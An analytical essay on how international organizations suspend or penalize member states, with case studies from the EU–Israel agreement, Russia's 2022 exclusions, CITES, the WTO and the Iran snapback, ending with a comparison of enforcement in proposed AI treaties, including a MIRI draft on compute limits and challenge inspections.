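The two researchers then used a statistical model for rare events to see what distinguished the countries that organizations suspended or threatened to suspend. Countries where democracy had declined more were more likely to be targets. Moving from a two-point improvement to a two-point decline on a 21-point democracy scale raised the probability by 0.4 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but large compared with the average, which is below 1 percent. Countries that an organization had previously suspended and readmitted were 29 percentage points more likely to become targets again,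 though the sample included only two of them. Poorer and smaller countries, and those that voted less often with the United States at the UN, also seemed more at risk, but these effects were not statistically significant.

The published study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Credible Commitments?* (2019), used data for 1980 to 2010 and reached a firmer conclusion about power. Members protected geopolitically important states from suspension, especially those with large oil reserves. Voting rules and the size of the organization also mattered, because they could create more opportunities to block a decision. The study therefore supports both sides of the dispute, since protecting oil producers is politics and the voting rules are part of the text.

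Grundsfeld compared regional organizations that had a member in common and so faced the same event. His case studies suggested that whether an organization suspended the country depended most on its relationship with the accused government. Differences in the suspension clauses, in the country's relative power and in how firmly each organization had adopted the violated norm appeared to matter less.

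These findings are less contradictory than they seem. A country's oil reserves are the same whichever organization is deciding, so they may explain why no organization suspends it, but not why one does and another doesn't. Grundsfeld also described his case studies as a test of plausibility, so they are weak evidence that voting rules don't matter. One of his own examples involves two organizations with very different rules. The Council of Europe suspended Russia in 2022, but the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) did not. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Belarus alone could have blocked a suspension.

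A suspension can also serve purposes that have little to do with the violation. *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020) includes the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the organizations that have punished members over democratic crises. In June 2012 Mercosur suspended Paraguay after its congress removed the president in a hurried impeachment. The other members then admitted Venezuela, whose entry Paraguay's senate had been blocking.

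### Suspending a treaty after a serious breach

Governments can sometimes suspend a treaty even if it has no enforcement clause. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, applies when a party commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* (2023). If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one can invoke the breach on its own.

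Some experts think Article 60 also allows members to suspend or expel a state from an international organization, because a treaty creates the organization. In 1971, the World Court relied on the rule about material breach when it upheld the General Assembly's decision to end South Africa's mandate to govern Namibia. However, Article 60 requires unanimity, which makes it harder to use than most written clauses.

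Buscemi saw other difficulties. It is debatable whether a state that invades its neighbor has materially breached, say, a treaty on marine science. Article 60 is also meant to restore the balance between parties after one breaches the treaty, whereas organizations usually suspend a member to change its behavior.

### Human rights clauses in EU agreements

Since the 1990s the EU has avoided some of these arguments by writing the ground for suspension into its agreements with other countries. Most of its trade and cooperation agreements call respect for human rights and democratic principles an "essential element", so a serious violation counts as a material breach.

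The EU has used its human rights clauses mainly against poor countries that depended on its aid. Under the Cotonou Agreement of 2000 with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, the EU had to invite an accused government to consultations before taking "appropriate measures", with suspension as the last resort. It held such consultations more than a dozen times, mostly with African governments but also with Fiji, and often after coups, as in Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Madagascar. The measures mostly withheld aid, which cost European companies little.

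The agreement with Israel, in force since 2000, has a similar clause in Article 2. According to JURIST's *EU declines to suspend Israel trade agreement despite international pleas*, a push by Spain and Ireland in 2024 led to a finding that Israel had "likely" breached its obligations. In September 2025 the Commission proposed suspending some trade provisions, which would have affected about €5.8 billion of Israeli exports. Israel called the proposals "morally and politically distorted".

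The vote needed depends on how much of the agreement the EU suspends. Al-Monitor's *EU divided on suspension of Israel pact as Spain pushes for action* (2026) reported that suspending the trade provisions requires a qualified majority, while full suspension requires unanimity. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, argued that the wording of the EU treaties and the EU court's rulings allow the Council to suspend the agreement by qualified majority, even though the treaties require unanimity for association agreements like this one.

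Unanimity cannot be the whole explanation, because the proposal to suspend only the trade provisions, which needs a qualified majority, has not passed either. When foreign ministers met on April 21, 2026, Spain, Slovenia and Ireland supported suspension, and Germany and Italy opposed it. Germany's minister called for "critical, constructive dialogue" with Israel, and Denmark's saw no sign of a majority for any action on the agreement. The Council did not vote because supporters lacked a qualified majority, according to *Council once again fails to suspend EU–Israel Association Agreement despite clear breaches*, a statement by the S&D Group, the Socialists in the European Parliament. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, told reporters that she "didn't see a shift in positions" (Ynet, *EU fails to back push to suspend Israel ties*).

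Germany and Italy could not have blocked the measure alone. They have about 32 percent of the EU's population, and blocking a qualified majority takes more than 35 percent and at least four governments. At least two other governments must have been unwilling to support it. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so these governments did not have to oppose the measure openly.

Ministers then looked for another way to apply pressure. In July they discussed a Commission paper with three options for goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank: import licenses, prohibitive tariffs or a ban (The Jerusalem Post, *EU discusses trade ban, tariffs against West Bank settlements*). Kallas said that a ban had the most support (Euronews, *Full ban on settlement trade gets ‘most' EU support, Kallas says*, 2026). Ten days later, Euronews reported that governments still had not agreed on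 a way forward (*EU struggling to find path to sanctioning Israeli settlements*, 2026).

Comparing Israel with the African cases suggests that politics matters more than wording. The "essential element" clauses are much alike, and the EU found that Israel had probably breached its clause, yet Israel has kept its trade terms. But the cases also differ in that a coup is a single event that a new government can reverse by holding elections, whereas Israel denies that its conduct is a violation. Israel also trades far more with the EU than most of the African countries did, with €42.6 billion in goods traded in 2024, so cutting its access would hurt some European companies.

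### Russia in 2022: penalties without a clause

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several organizations did the opposite and penalized a member although their rules did not provide for it. Buscemi also recorded the legal ground for each measure she catalogued. Of the 13 organizations on her list, seven relied on a specific rule and the World Bank gave no legal ground. The other five had no rule that clearly covered what they did:

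| Organization | Measure | What its rules provided | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations | Suspended Russia and Belarus | Nothing on suspension for this kind of conduct | 34, 0 and 1 (11 absent) |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | Suspended Russia | Loss of rights only for unpaid dues | 18, 1 and 1 |
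| Danube Commission, which oversees shipping on the river | Rejected the credentials of Russia's representatives | No suspension of members | 9, 1 and 1 |
| ILO | Ended technical cooperation, except humanitarian work, and stopped inviting Russia to optional meetings | A separate procedure for breaches of labour conventions | 42, 2 and 8 |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Suspended Russia's observer status | Power to grant observer status, but no rule on suspending it | Not published |

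None of these votes would have met the standard in Article 60. The one vote against at the marine science council and at the Danube Commission may have been Russia's own, but another member abstained in each case. Eleven members were absent from the vote at the postal and telecommunications conference.

The ILO's measures show that a missing clause can matter little when members want to act. Its Governing Body penalized Russia about a month after the invasion, with no clause to rely on. For Belarus, the ILO had Article 33 and a commission's findings, but it took almost 19 years to use them.

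China, Brazil, Indonesia and others objected that the ILO was not the place to discuss security. According to Buscemi, the members that opposed the measures did not mention the lack of a legal basis in the ILO Constitution.

The legal arguments for such measures are contested. If an organization's rules let it suspend a member completely, they arguably also let it take away some of the member's rights. Buscemi thought it difficult to infer any such power where the rules don't mention one. Organizations might instead justify their measures as countermeasures. But the draft rules on the responsibility of international organizations, written by the UN's International Law Commission, would allow countermeasures against a member only if they are consistent with the organization's own rules and no other appropriate means are available. None of the organizations that penalized Russia described its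 measures as countermeasures. A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because members in Russia's position usually have no formal way to appeal.

Members can even act against an explicit voting rule. The Arab League's rule on suspension is Article 18 (Hardt and Sasley 2018, *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension*), which requires a unanimous decision of all members except the accused. In November 2011 the League suspended Syria over its violent suppression of protests, although Lebanon and Yemen voted against it. Syria called the decision illegal but did not regain its seat until 2023.

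Members can also reject a delegation's credentials when an enforcement clause is missing or hard to use. The UN General Assembly did this to South Africa in 1974, and the Danube Commission did much the same to Russia in 2022. In a study of regional human rights organizations, Steininger (2021) called using credentials this way "irregular suspension".

However, the improvised measures were mostly mild. Russia lost its place in technical meetings, some services and access to data or projects, but the measures did not require any state to impose economic sanctions. No majority has found a comparable way to take away Russia's seat on the Security Council.

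Where organizations had a rule, its wording also mattered. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The rule required two thirds of members present and voting, which excludes abstentions, so the measure passed with 79 percent. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 53 percent and the measure would have failed. At the UN's tourism organization, press reports gave the vote on suspending Russia as 40 to 11, with 40 abstentions. Support was 78 percent under the rule the organization used, but would have been 44 percent if abstentions had counted.

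A clause can also be too severe to be useful. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* allow a majority of its governors, holding a majority of the voting power, to suspend a member that fails to meet its obligations to the Bank. A suspended member loses its membership after a year unless the governors vote to restore it to good standing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Bank halted its programs in Russia and Belarus but did not suspend either country. It may have had little choice, because the invasion did not obviously breach an obligation to the Bank. Halting programs was also easier to reverse than suspending the countries.

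### The organizations that did nothing

Buscemi's list includes only organizations that publicly restricted Russia's participation, so it cannot show how often the lack of a clause prevented action. Some organizations did not answer her questions, and others would not let her publish how members had voted.

*Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, by Burmester and von Borzyskowski, fills much of this gap with a dataset of more than 90 organizations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025, including those that took no action. If Buscemi's list is nearly complete, only about one in seven of these organizations restricted Russia in the first four months after the 2022 invasion.

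A rough calculation shows why the organizations that did not act matter. In their 2014 draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found a suspension clause in 34 percent of 229 charters. If the same was true of 90 organizations with Russia as a member or observer, about 31 had a clause and 59 did not. The seven organizations that relied on a specific rule would then be 23 percent of those with a clause, and the five that acted without one would be 8 percent of the rest. Two of the seven used rules on observers or data rather than suspension clauses. Leaving them out lowers the first figure to 16 percent, which would still be about twice the rate for organizations without a clause.

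The clause itself might not explain the difference, because organizations whose members care about democracy and human rights may be more likely both to write suspension clauses and to use them. Most of the five organizations that acted without a clause were European technical bodies, where Russia had few allies, so they were especially likely to have enough votes to act.

Burmester and von Borzyskowski statistically modeled when each organization first acted and whether it later went further. They found that members' preferences and the organization's authority together shaped whether and how it excluded Russia. A clause alone is a poor predictor of action. In the 2014 draft, 18 charters had both a suspension clause and a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, but only five of those organizations had ever suspended a member for political backsliding.

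## Can drafting remove the need for a willing accuser? Automatic penalties and reverse votes

Most suspension clauses take effect only when one government accuses another and enough others vote with it. Some negotiators have tried to write rules that require less courage from governments. A penalty can follow from a fact, such as an unpaid bill, without a vote. Scientists or officials can start the procedure instead of a government. Or a measure can go ahead unless members agree to stop it, as with the challenge inspection, which has never been used. Four other rules that work in one of these ways have been used.

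### Losing the UN vote over unpaid dues

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. UN staff compare the two numbers, and the Secretary-General sends the Assembly a list of the members over the limit. The Assembly votes only on whether to exempt a member that cannot pay for reasons beyond its control.

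Arab News reported that the list had ten countries in January 2021. To get their votes back, Iran had to pay about $16.3 million and Niger $6,733. The Assembly exempted three of the ten: Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia. ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva, has since counted four countries over the limit.

The rule seems to work on governments that can find the money. Iran blamed American sanctions for its arrears, but it regained its vote in June 2021 by paying with funds frozen in South Korea. It lost the vote again in January 2022 and paid the same way within weeks.

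The automatic penalty worked much less well against a great power. By late 1964 the Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed and was over the limit for unpaid contributions, and France was about to join it. The United States wanted to apply Article 19. Other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave, so the Assembly got through almost its whole session without voting on anything, and the question of who could vote hardly arose. In August 1965 the United States gave up, and the Soviet Union escaped the penalty without any government having to vote to spare it.

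The next such case may be the United States, which pays more than any other member. According to *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, in the newsletter Casque Bleu, the country was fast approaching the threshold. An exemption would be hard to justify, because Washington has chosen not to pay.

### Trade suspensions under the wildlife convention

CITES, a 1973 convention, regulates international trade in wild animals and plants that trade could endanger. It had 185 parties in December 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Its strongest penalty is a recommendation that all parties stop trading with a country, either in one species or in every species the convention covers.

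When CITES has recently moved a species to a less strict list, any CITES member or the scientists on its Animals Committee or Plants Committee can report a problem. The convention's Secretariat then tries to resolve it with the country concerned. If that fails, the case goes to the Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments, which may recommend a trade suspension after consulting the country. CITES also has a nearly automatic penalty for missing trade reports. A country that fails to send them in for three years in a row, without a good reason, can lose its trade in all listed species.

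CITES has used these powers against dozens of countries since the 1980s, whereas some clauses of the UN Charter have never been used. According to CITES, five of the 14 plant cases that the Standing Committee dealt with under one review procedure in March 2022 involved a suspension.

Rich and middle-income countries have faced suspensions too. CITES suspended Italy's trade in listed species in 1992 because of weak controls and restored it the next year after Italy promised reforms. In March 2023 it suspended Mexico's commercial trade in listed species because Mexico had no adequate plan against illegal totoaba fishing, which also kills the last vaquita porpoises. The suspension ended in less than three weeks, after Mexico submitted a better plan.

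Governments probably give in for several reasons. Exporters lose money at once and complain to their own ministers. Customs officers in the importing countries can carry out the penalty by refusing a permit, which costs their governments little. The accused country also knows how to end the suspension, often by producing a law, a report or a quota, which it can do within months. A suspension gives much less leverage over a country that exports little wildlife or has lost control of its forests.

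A penalty with a technical trigger can still depend on a committee's decision, as Cambodia's monkey trade shows. Cambodia is a major supplier of long-tailed macaques for medical research. In five of its six registered breeding facilities, the CITES Secretariat found reported births "disproportionately high relative to what is considered biologically possible", according to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025). This suggests that dealers were passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. The Secretariat recommended suspending the trade, but the Standing Committee rejected the recommendation in February 2025.

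Rise for Animals' *CITES sides with industry* cites an account that the countries buying the monkeys did most of the blocking. Rise for Animals campaigns against animal experiments, so it is not neutral, but the explanation is plausible. The importers in the Mexican case had little to lose, whereas these importers would have lost a supply that their drug companies wanted, and they had a say in the decision.

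### Reverse votes at the World Trade Organization

Before 1995 the world trade system decided disputes by consensus, so the losing government could block a ruling against itself. The system authorized retaliation only once, by the Netherlands against the United States in the 1950s, and the Netherlands never carried it out.

The WTO reversed this rule. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists the three stages at which a request now goes through unless every member opposes it: setting up a panel of judges, adopting the panel's report or the report on an appeal, and authorizing retaliation. Blocking a request would require opposition from the very government that wants it approved, so in practice nobody can stop a case at these stages.

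But the WTO never starts a case itself. A government that thinks another has broken the rules must complain, negotiate, argue before a panel and then give the loser time to comply. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may withdraw trade benefits, usually by raising tariffs, up to a value that arbitrators set. Higher tariffs also hurt the winner's own consumers and importers. The accuser still bears the burden described in the first view, although a trading partner that has lost sales has a stronger reason to accept it than a bystander would.

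*Towards Sounder and Fairer WTO Retaliation*, a 2008 article, counted six disputes since 1995 in which members had authorized retaliation and four in which the winner had carried it out. The number of authorizations has grown since then. Between 1995 and 2013, Canada made seven requests to retaliate, and the European Union and the United States made six each, according to VoxEU. The United States was the target of 24 requests, several of them over a single American law.

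Small economies benefit less from the right to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2013 the WTO allowed it to withhold $21 million a year in intellectual property rights, but it has not done so. A country of about 100,000 people can't do much damage to the American economy, and it risks losing tourists and investors.

Authorized retaliation can have an effect even if it is never carried out. Brazil won the right to retaliate over American cotton subsidies in 2009 and published a list of goods it would tax. The United States then agreed to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off. So unused authorizations include successes as well as failures. Froese found mixed results for retaliation overall, and Taylor, a law professor, found that losing governments had used gaps in the rules to delay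 compliance for long periods, sometimes permanently.

### How one member stopped the appeals

The reverse vote covers the three stages, but not the appointment of the people who hear appeals. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, and each appeal needed three of them. Choosing new members required an ordinary consensus, so any government could block it.

The United States complained that the Appellate Body was going beyond its mandate and missing its deadlines, and from 2017 it refused to let the selection of new members begin. The terms of two of the last three members ended on December 10, 2019, and the Appellate Body could no longer take new cases.

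This again let a losing government block a ruling, which the reverse vote had prevented. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the case by appealing to a body that has no judges. At the end of 2022, 25 disputes were stalled this way, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The European Union, China and several others have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, but that agreement does not bind the United States.

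### Snapback, step by step

Snapback applies the same idea to the Security Council. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and the Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to bring the sanctions back that Russia and China could not veto. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) set out how:

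1. Any state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". It needs no partner and no finding by inspectors.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
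4. If the notifying state reports in the meantime that the issue has been resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.

The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, not on one to impose sanctions, so any accuser with a permanent seat can bring the sanctions back with a veto. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, write that some diplomats called this reversing the power of the veto. They add that the accuser doesn't need a veto, since the sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes.

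Unless the sanctions had already returned, the whole arrangement, including this power, would expire on October 18, 2025, and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear program. Iran also said on record that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal.

### The attempt that nobody recognized

The United States, which had left the deal in May 2018, was the first government to invoke the snapback mechanism. On August 14, 2020, it failed to win an extension of the arms embargo on Iran, with only one other Security Council member voting in favor. Six days later it notified the Council that Iran was in breach (Just Security 2020).

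The United States based its claim to still be a participant in the Iran deal on the wording of the texts. The resolution names it among the participants, the deal has no withdrawal clause, and neither text explains what happens to a participant that stops taking part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) points out. Almost every other Council member replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to act. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but other governments did not treat them as restored.

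Drafting had removed the vote on sanctions, but not the need for other members to agree that the right state had pulled the trigger.

### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal. Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021, and its enriched uranium eventually reached nearly 50 times the deal's limit of 202.8 kilograms, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Although snapback made it easy to act, the three governments waited until August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the power expired, to notify the Council.

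The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with its uranium stockpile and resumed serious talks. Iran went part of the way by reaching its agreement with the IAEA in Cairo during the 30 days, but the governments did not think that was enough.

On September 19 the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted in favor, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at the end of September 27.

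Under ordinary rules the sanctions would not have returned. Even if all nine opponents of relief had voted for new sanctions, the minimum for a resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed them. The reverse vote decided the outcome, and the accusers did not need their own vetoes because relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed.

Russia, China and Iran called the notification "null and void". Russia argued that the three governments had to finish the deal's own dispute procedure first, and that they had only begun it, in 2020, without the other participants' agreement. It also argued that they had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to enforce it. China blamed the American withdrawal. The British representative answered that the resolution required only a notification by a participant.

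The resolution's text favors the British reading on procedure, because it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure but sets binding deadlines once a notification arrives. The argument about the accusers' own conduct is harder to dismiss. International law leaves room for doubt about whether a state can enforce an agreement it has itself broken, and the resolution does not address the question. No court has ruled on either point.

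### Who applies the sanctions

UN staff notified all members that the old resolutions applied again, over Iran's objection. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) amended the EU's own sanctions on September 29. In *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025), the law firm Debevoise expected little practical effect on international business, since Western companies had already largely left Iran.

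Russia and China do not consider themselves bound, because they hold that the Council's role ended for good on October 18, 2025. The US government says through VOA that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo.

The committee supervising the sanctions, which decides by consensus, did little in its first nine months. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) records that the committee held no meetings and approved neither an American update to the list of targets nor the eight experts whom the UN had proposed to monitor violations. It did receive 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze, so some governments were applying the rules carefully enough to ask permission.

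On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the experts' mandate, although 11 members supported it. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that France was considering a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Two weeks later, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the United States was pushing for such a body.

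Sievers and Daws noticed in 2020 that Resolution 2231 made the return of the sanctions automatic but did not say explicitly who would supervise them afterward. Sievers and Daws presumed that the old committee would return, probably with a panel of experts. But the committee and the panel both depended on the ordinary rules, under which Russia and China could block them. The WTO's members had left a similar gap with the Appellate Body.

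Iran recalled its ambassadors from London, Paris and Berlin but pledged to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, TRT Balkan reported. Iran denied any obligation to comply and suspended most of its cooperation with inspectors. The sanctions have not brought its nuclear program back within the old limits. The war that began with Israeli and American strikes in February 2026 makes it impossible to judge what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

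### The steps that still need governments

| Rule | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Who carries out the penalty | How a violation comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Article 19 | UN staff | The General Assembly, by an exemption | The UN, which does not count the vote | The UN's own accounts |
| CITES suspension | Scientists, officials or a member | The Standing Committee, by declining | Importing countries | Trade reports, breeding data |
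| WTO retaliation | The member that lost trade | All members together, including the winner | The winner, with its own tariffs | Exporters notice |
| Snapback | One state in the deal | Nine Council members, with no veto | Every UN member | IAEA inspectors, if Iran admits them |

A violator suffers a penalty only if someone detects the violation, someone starts the procedure, the decision goes through and members carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 60, 50, 30 and 50 percent. The violator then suffers a penalty 4.5 percent of the time. If a reverse vote makes the decision certain, the figure rises to 15 percent, but most violations still go unpunished.

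The actual gain could be larger or smaller than that. Accusers may come forward more readily if they know they cannot lose a vote. But the governments that would have voted against a penalty are often the ones whose help it needs. Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions on Iran, so they declined to apply them. An ordinary vote at least reveals such opposition before the penalty starts.

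Article 19 needs no willing accuser because the UN controls its members' votes and can stop counting one without any other government having to act. This method only works for benefits the organization controls, such as votes, services or money, and these may matter little to the governments most willing to break the rules.

Detection is harder to automate. The deal with Iran could have tied the return of sanctions to a number, such as its 202.8-kilogram limit on enriched uranium, so that no government would have had to accuse Iran. For years the IAEA published figures far above that limit. But the agency has been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing of June 2025, so a trigger based on its size would have no verified figure to use. The CITES rule on missing trade reports suggests a partial answer, since it treats the failure to provide information as the violation. A similar rule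 for Iran would have made inspectors' loss of access to the uranium a ground for sanctions, but it would have needed an exception for cases where another country's attack caused the loss.

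## What AI agreements and drafts say about enforcement

No treaty written specifically for AI was in force in late 2026. The closest was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, it takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organization's member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union that May. The convention therefore cannot take effect before February 2027. The United States signed on the first day, and China has not signed.

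The Council of Europe's AI convention has no penalties. It provides for reports by governments, national oversight bodies, and the settlement of disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means the governments choose. Governments can decide how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Any fine on a company would therefore come from national or EU law. The Council of Europe can suspend its members, as it did Russia, but it can't do this to the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan or Uruguay, which signed the convention but are not members.

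The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. A panel of 40 scientists reports on what AI can do and what risks it brings, and governments discuss AI at a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can investigate or penalize a government. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable in an emergency, but neither it nor the dialogue limits what either country may build, so there is nothing yet to enforce.

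### An "IAEA for AI"

People who want something stronger, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often suggest the IAEA as a model. Wasil (2024), a policy researcher, tested the idea in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* against the experience of the IAEA and the OPCW in Iran, Syria and Russia. He pointed out that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish, so punishment depends on governments, above all the great powers.

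The great powers agreed on sanctions against Iran and then on the 2015 deal, which the American withdrawal in 2018 badly weakened. Russia blocked stricter measures against Syria in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW did not officially investigate the allegations.

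Wasil chose cases in which the organizations had run into trouble, so these cases can't be used to judge how often ordinary monitoring works. The Russian case is still the most relevant one for AI, because the United States and China, which lead in AI, have vetoes in the Security Council, as Russia does. Iran and Syria are middle-sized states that relied on more powerful friends.

Wasil still thought inspections worthwhile, because a trusted body can establish facts that governments then act on. He also did not think an AI agreement had to last forever. Some proposals would ban the most dangerous research everywhere except in one secure international laboratory. He thought such a laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to work out how to build very advanced AI safely, depending on relations between the great powers.

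### A draft built around two powers

A much more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think building artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles of treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Their early steps include hotlines between American and Chinese officials, much like the channel announced in 2026.

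The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what developers used to train some leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Governments must also move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, supervises a technical body that coordinates the monitoring. The Council takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

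Four articles deal with enforcement:

| Article | What it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| X, challenge inspections | Inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, at most 20 times a year in any one country | The Council, by consensus |
| XI, disputes | An accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Council may then require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions | The Council, presumably by consensus |
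| XII, protective actions | Cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes to stop work on superintelligence | Each state for itself, with a review by the Council |
| XV, withdrawal | A state leaves after 12 months' notice and gives up or disables its large chip clusters | The state that leaves |

Several details would make accusations easier. The Council can propose an inspection based on an analysis by the technical body's staff, so no government has to accuse another. People who report hidden chips or secret training runs get legal protection and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families. The limit of 20 inspections a year is also far above the one or two that Tucker's experts thought healthy for the chemical weapons treaty, so inspections could become routine.

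### A hidden training run in a Council member

Suppose Japan sees signs of a secret training run in China. (The procedure would be the same if the suspect were the United States.) Japan notifies China, the head of the technical body and the Council. China has five days to explain itself, and it denies everything. Japan then requests a challenge inspection.

The inspection needs the agreement of both Council members, and China is one of them. The draft's voting rules do not require a member to stand aside in its own case, so China can refuse. It can probably also block a finding that it broke the agreement, because that would be a Council decision too. Without a finding, the Council cannot call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Japan could appeal to the UN Security Council, but China has a veto there as well. Any further response would depend on what Japan, the United States and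 others are prepared to do on their own, from sanctions up to force.

The deadlines are short, but a small violation could be over before they expire. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 10,000 of them, running at half speed, would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours, well before China's explanation was due. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster almost eight months. The procedure is therefore fast enough to catch the most dangerous runs before they finish, if the Council agrees to use it.

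China or the United States could also veto an inspection of a suspected site in a country close to it. Another provision requires both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some arguments, but a suspected state could still refuse to approve enough names.

Scher and colleagues write that they modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They kept any member's right to request an inspection and the short deadlines, but they replaced the reverse vote with consensus and let an accused Council member vote. They also modeled their Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, where no member has a veto.

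A refusal would also be weak evidence of a violation, as it was in Syria when the IAEA's requests for access were voluntary. The agreement gives Council members the right to vote against an inspection, and an innocent government might well do so to protect a military data center.

### The reasons for consensus

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for letting the two powers control the agreement. No agreement can work unless both join, so it has to respect the strategic interests of both. A small Council can update the rules quickly as the technology changes. Consensus makes it harder to loosen the limits under short-term pressure. They also wanted each country to give up as little autonomy as possible, and they expected neither to rely on an international body for its security.

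These are good reasons for a veto over changes to the rules. If either country can block a higher limit on training, the agreement stays strict. But a veto over inspections weakens the agreement, because a government that hides a large training run can keep inspectors out with its own vote. A developer who declares a medium-sized run, by contrast, needs both countries' approval. The commentary on Article X calls inspections critical and warns that without a credible threat of detection, countries may fear that their rivals are cheating, but it does not explain why inspections should follow the same rule as amendments.

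The best defense of the rule is that the draft relies on much more than challenge inspections. The technical body must give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered, and each government also verifies compliance with its own intelligence services. The United States would not need China's permission to watch a site by satellite, track its electricity use or question a defector. An agreement between two countries that spy on each other extensively may need fewer formal inspections than one with 193 members. Still, the drafters concede that intelligence may fail in places such as military facilities, where a government would probably put a secret project.

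### The same treaty with a majority vote

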